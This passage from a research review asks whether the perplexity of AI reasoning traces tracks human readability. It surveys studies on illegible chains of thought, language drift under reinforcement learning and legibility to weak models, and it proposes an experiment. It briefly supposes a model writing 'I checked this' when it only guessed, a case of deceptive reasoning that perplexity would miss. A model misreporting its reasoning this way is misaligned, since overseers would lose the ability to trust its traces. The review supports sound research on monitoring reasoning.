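The last column shows the measure they propose, the rank-surprisal ratio. It is the average rank of a trace's tokens among the student's predictions divided by the tokens' average surprise, and a lower value is better. For example, a single token that is the student's second choice, with a probability of 10%, has a ratio of 2/2.30, or 0.87. A first choice with a probability of 90% has a ratio of 1/0.105, or 9.5, and a 50th choice with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of 50/6.91, or 7.2. The ratio is therefore low for tokens that the student would seldom pick but still ranks near the top of its list. Across teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results after training.

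In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that all these scores measure how well a trace fits the student, not how efficiently the student can learn from it. Their method estimates how fast the student's training loss would fall, and in their tests it chose better traces than the earlier methods.

Student perplexity is still used in distillation. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the teacher writes several candidates for each stretch of a trace, and the student's perplexity on them helps determine which to continue. The student first trains on a few of the teacher's traces, which changes what text has low perplexity for it before the candidates are scored.

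*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that the best teacher is the one whose traces have the lowest average loss under the student, counting only the early tokens. Earlier tests found that choosing by low surprise works badly, but they averaged over whole traces. At the start of a trace, the student has little earlier text to copy, so repetition can't yet lower the loss.

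## Whether perplexity tracks the readability of reasoning traces

A trace that teaches a student model well can still be hard for a person to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on several kinds of trace for questions about the timing of events. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The researchers then showed 100 people five examples each, all of one kind, and asked them to rate statements on a five-point scale. For "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", R1's traces scored 3.46, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces 4.54, and traces from a simple algorithm 4.84. Readers also found R1's traces by far the most mentally demanding.

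Bhambri and colleagues didn't measure perplexity. No published study appears to have compared the perplexity of reasoning traces with human ratings of their readability, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies that measure one or the other, and from a few that compare perplexity with human understanding of other kinds of text.

### Illegible traces

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined traces from 14 models. GPT-4o graded each trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final response. Claude models' traces were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces. Traces were also less legible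 on harder questions. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the models were using text that people couldn't read. But part of the loss may have come from shortening the reasoning.

Jose's results for R1 have not replicated well. Jose had used R1 through an outside company that hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with R1 hosted by a different company, using 100 graduate-level science questions and three traces for each. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. No trace scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7.

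The second company's R1 was also wrong less often on questions where the original traces had been highly illegible (48% of the time, compared with 78% for the first company's version). The most likely explanation is that the first company had set the model up badly. Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

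A badly configured server can also affect perplexity. If it changes which tokens R1 outputs, the text in effect comes from a damaged version of R1, and it could have high perplexity even when scored by a correctly running R1.

The grading is uncertain too. Jose had heard from others that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limits of model judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Judge models also tend to rate predictable text higher, which could affect their legibility grades.

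Reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces hard to read. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model without any human-written reasoning. Simply scaling up the usual method gave repetitive, poorly readable traces, so they added a stage in which the model learned from its own shortest correct traces, after removing the parts it labelled redundant. A judge model rated the final model's traces clearly more comprehensible than those of rival models. This evidence again comes from a model's ratings, but it suggests that readability depends heavily on the details of training.

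### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Sullivan and Koller measured legibility by testing whether a reader could use a trace. They trained three small base models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by imitation of worked solutions and five times by outcome-based reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller then cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, read the partial trace without the problem and predicted the final answer. For example, if the trace says that Sarah spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, a model can predict 16 before the trace gives the total. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

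In a second test, the readers were the other four models trained in the same way from the same base. The next table compares the two training methods by the area between their success curves across the cut-off points, so the figures aren't percentages. A negative figure means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
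| Three instruction-tuned models | Most accurate | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same training | Most accurate | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same training | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow, even for models that had gone through the same training. Sullivan and Koller infer that each training run changed the traces in a different way. If so, one trained model may assign high perplexity to another's traces, even when the two share a base model and training problems.

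Qwen was the exception. Its traces were about equally legible after either kind of training, and its reinforcement-learning runs were better at following one another's traces. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to what the base model could already do, and suggest that language drifts when the task is new to the model. Base Qwen solved about 61% of the problems, counting both its first answer and its last, since base models often went on to invent further questions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 79%, and about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. The base versions of Llama and Gemma solved only 8% and 3%, so they had much more to learn.

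With only three models, other differences between Qwen and the rest could also explain the result. For instance, the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning were better at mathematics than those trained by imitation, which may have helped them guess where a partial trace was heading. The advantage shrank from 0.56 to 0.39 when the writers had similar accuracy.

The measure also depends on when a trace reveals its answer, so a trace that reveals it early will score well even if the explanation is poor. Sullivan and Koller treat the three outside readers as a rough stand-in for human language, because three different models are unlikely to have drifted from it in exactly the same way. But post-trained models predict one another's text well, so their differences from human language may not cancel out. No person took the test, and Sullivan and Koller didn't compare its results with perplexity.

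### Why the two directions of KL divergence disagree

Sullivan and Koller formally measure drift as KL(human||model), which averages over what people write. Trace perplexity averages over what the model writes, so the two measures could rank models differently even if we had perfect knowledge of human language.

Suppose people phrase a step in one of four ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, as in the earlier four-token example. The scorer uses the same probabilities. The table shows what happens when a model narrows its choices.

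| How the model chooses | Drift, KL(human‖model) | Log-perplexity of its text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 0 | 1.03 | 2.81 |
| Commonest phrasing 97%, others 1% each | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Commonest phrasing 99.7%, others 0.1% each | 1.73 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Rarest phrasing 99.7%, others 0.1% each | 5.53 | 2.99 | 19.9 |

In the second and third rows, the model writes nothing odd, but it has nearly stopped using three phrasings that together make up 40% of what people write. Its drift is therefore large, even though its text has lower perplexity than human text. As the probabilities of those phrasings approach zero, drift grows without limit while log-perplexity settles at 0.51. Both numbers rise only in the last row, where the model uses an unusual phrasing most often.

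To prove that drift can be unlimited, Sullivan and Koller construct a series of models that concentrate more and more on a single trace for each problem, the one a person would be least likely to write. Drift becomes infinite because the probability of every other trace shrinks to zero, so this proof, too, would work equally well if the models concentrated on the most natural trace.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. The best possible model gives all its probability to the best answer to each problem. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite even if it explains everything in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as language drift. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a correct answer after a typical human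 trace would mean that the trace's words had changed meaning. But a model could reason like the few people who get the problem right. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that better reasoning must become harder to read.

Perplexity measured in the two directions can also diverge in real training. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the trained model's traces became more predictable to the base model, while the base model's solutions became less predictable to the trained model. If the base model stands in for human writers, trace perplexity fell while drift grew.

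Perplexity also depends on which model scores the reasoning. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (August 2026) report that five of seven open-weight scorers assigned higher average perplexity to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning. This is possible under the cross-entropy identity if the other models' choices vary much less than the scorer's own.

### Five kinds of trace

The following table compares five kinds of text that a trace might contain. The entries are predictions, not results, and assume that the scorer is a base model trained mostly on ordinary prose, with the problem in its context.

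| Kind of trace | Predicted perplexity | Predicted readability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | Moderate | High |
| Repetitive filler | Very low | Each sentence is clear, but the argument is hard to find |
| A person's terse notes | High | High for the writer and some specialists, low for others |
| Word salad | Very high | None |
| Ordinary words in private senses | Low to moderate | Seems high, but the reader is misled |

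A study by Just and colleagues found that repetition makes tokens far more predictable, but it didn't test whether people could follow the repetitive traces. Readers in Bhambri's study found R1's long traces demanding, but those traces differed from the summaries used for comparison in more than repetition.

Word salad should have high raw perplexity, just as random tokens have a high Binoculars score, unless the scorer has learned to write the same way. The faulty R1 server produced text such as "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products", which nostalgebraist calls "token soup". Almost any model of English would assign this text low probability, so measuring its perplexity with a separate scorer would probably have exposed the problem without a judge.

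The prediction about terse notes is untested. Someone solving a puzzle might write "n odd → no. try 6, ok". The missing words would have made the next ones easier to predict, so each remaining token is more surprising. A colleague who knows the puzzle could still follow the note easily.

The hardest case to detect would be a model that uses ordinary words with a private meaning. If a model writes "I checked this" when it has only guessed, the sentence has low perplexity because it is ordinary English, and a reader will wrongly believe that the model checked. Sullivan and Koller give a milder example from one of their Llama models, which confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Perplexity may rise if the new meaning leads to unusual combinations of words, but this isn't guaranteed.

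If these predictions are right, the correlation between perplexity and readability depends on which traces a researcher collects. Lower perplexity would correlate strongly with better readability in a sample of clear prose and word salad, but with worse readability in a sample of clear prose and repetitive filler. A mixture of all five could produce almost any correlation.

### Perplexity and human understanding of other text

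The closest test so far uses computer code. Earlier work had found that the perplexity of single tokens matched signs of confusion in programmers' eye movements and brain activity. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) extended this work by asking whether a whole piece of code is also harder to understand when its perplexity is high. They measured perplexity with a Qwen model built for programming.

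Researchers compared the perplexity of 50 Java methods with how well 63 developers and students had answered questions about the code. The rank correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For 20 short functions whose output people had tried to predict, it was 0.26. Neither correlation was statistically significant. In another 171 cases, where programmers had revised code to make it easier to understand, the original had higher perplexity than the revision only 47.4% of the time, slightly less than chance.

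The samples are too small to rule out a useful relation. The first result, from 50 methods, is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4. But Rong and colleagues identify three reasons perplexity may predict difficulty poorly. A few tokens with extreme perplexity, often names or separators, can dominate the score. People disagree about which code is hard. The relation also changes with the scoring model, from strong for some models to weak or negative for others. All three problems could affect reasoning traces, which also contain names, numbers and symbols.

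Researchers who compute the perplexity of traces don't agree on what it means. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses a fixed model to score traces throughout training and treats changes in perplexity as changes in style. The method supports this claim, which is about how model-like the text is. *RedAct* (2026) rewrites the traces of AI agents to protect the skills they reveal. Rewriting raised perplexity under Qwen3-8B from 2.78 to 3.78, and *RedAct* goes beyond style by treating this modest increase as a sign that the text had not become unreadable.

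Two people also rated 50 of *RedAct*'s rewritten traces, which averaged 7.14 out of 10 for naturalness. The top marks went to text that fully resembled "a normal agent execution log", so "natural" here meant typical of a machine. Because the raters didn't score the original traces, their ratings can't show whether readability changes with perplexity.

*Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) uses a judge model instead of perplexity to measure the readability of technical web pages, because specialist terms and mathematical expressions raise perplexity without necessarily confusing the intended reader. Reasoning traces in mathematics and science also contain such terms and expressions.

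Some evidence supports using judge models to rate the readability of ordinary text. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automatic measures, not including perplexity, with human readability labels on five English collections. Judge models matched the labels most closely, with absolute rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.73, and beat traditional formulas based on word and sentence length. The texts were explanations, summaries and literary or informational excerpts. They were generally clear and grammatical, so the results may not apply to a long trace full of false starts.

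### Weaker models as readers

Sullivan and Koller adapted their guessing test partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). Roytburg's group tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's trace, using 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, longer and longer openings of each trace and had them try to finish the task. They counted correct answers, whereas Sullivan and Koller counted agreement with the writer.

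The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the openings. If accuracy is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after successive quarters of the traces, the score is 50%. If accuracy stays at 20% for the first three quarters and then jumps to 80%, the score is 35%, even though the complete traces are equally useful.

Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly a reasoning trace's help to a weak model is spread along the trace. It is the entropy of the point at which the weak model first gets the answer right, divided by the maximum possible entropy. With four possible points, it is 100% if each is equally common and 0% if the first correct answer always comes at the end. This matters because a trace that states the answer in its first sentence would have high first-order utility without explaining anything.

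The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 on the first measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and DeepSeek-R1 third. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39), and controlling for length barely changed this. Longer traces tended to help weak models more.

R1's high rank shows how much readability depends on the reader. In Bhambri's study, people gave the same model's traces the lowest ratings, though the tasks and the alternatives were different. A small model may benefit from having every step spelled out several times, which a person finds exhausting. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility could differ between weak models and people, and leave the comparison to future work.

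Transfer utility does predict how reliably a weak model flagged incorrect traces in one test. Weak models judged whether complete traces were correct, including some with deliberately inserted errors. On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini's error flags were more often correct for traces from models with high transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On science questions, the relation disappeared after controlling for length, perhaps because a weak model can't check facts it hasn't learned.

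Nobody seems to have compared transfer utility with perplexity directly, but three models appear both in this study and in the table of teachers from Yang, Lai and colleagues. In that table, Magistral-Small's traces were the least surprising to the student, followed by Qwen3-8B's and then GPT-OSS-20B's. For transfer utility, Magistral-Small ranked 12th, Qwen3-8B 5th and GPT-OSS-20B 9th. The least surprising traces of the three were therefore also the least helpful to weak readers, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies used different problems and readers.

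### A test that could separate the three meanings

An experiment could test whether low perplexity in a trace indicates that the text is typical of models, natural for humans or easy to read. It would need reasoning by people and models on the same problems. The people should write down their reasoning as they work, because a polished solution leaves out the false starts that fill a model's trace. The models should include a base model and checkpoints from several stages of its reinforcement learning. Each text would then get perplexity scores from several scoring models, with the problem in their context, and a comprehension score from human readers.

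The three readings make different predictions:

| Comparison | If low perplexity means model-likeness | If it means human naturalness | If it means readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and human reasoning that readers understand equally well | Model reasoning scores lower | Human reasoning scores lower | No difference |
| Clear and confusing reasoning, both by people | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Clear reasoning scores lower |
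| The same texts under different scorers | The order changes with the scorer | The order stays the same | The order stays the same |

The real answer could be a mixture, so the size of each difference would matter as well as its direction.

Deliberately scrambled traces would test every measure. Shuffling the words within sentences is an easy test because it should raise perplexity and destroy comprehension. Shuffling whole steps is a harder test because each sentence stays grammatical, so perplexity may rise only a little even though the argument no longer makes sense. A third test would imitate private senses of words by swapping two ordinary words, such as "sum" and "product", throughout a trace. A scorer with a long context could adapt to the swap after a few examples, but a reader who saw only part of the trace would be misled.

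Reporting a Binoculars-style ratio alongside raw perplexity would help identify texts that have low perplexity only because they are easy to continue. Repetitive filler lowers both actual and expected surprise, so it could have very low perplexity but an ordinary ratio. Computing the ratio for the scrambled traces would show how much gibberish raises it.

Comprehension scores should come from tasks, not from readers' preferences between traces. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people didn't check outputs better with the presentation of reasoning they preferred. Simpler step-by-step traces did more to help them detect and locate errors. In the new experiment, readers could therefore look for mistakes inserted into some of the traces. They could also summarise the model's main strategy, find the step at which the model became confident, and identify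 unnecessary steps, as readers were asked to do in *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display traces visually.

A study could also ask readers to guess the answer from the same partial traces that the weak models saw. This would show whether transfer utility is a good substitute for human comprehension, which is much more expensive to measure.

The sample would have to be larger than in the study of code. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 190 independent texts, while a study with 50 would miss it about 70% of the time. Several people should read each text, because individual readers disagree. The analysis should compare texts about the same problem, since a hard problem could both raise perplexity and lower comprehension. It should also report results for the scrambled traces separately. If perplexity predicted comprehension only when the scrambled traces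 were included, it could be used to detect gibberish but would reveal little about how well people can follow an ordinary trace.
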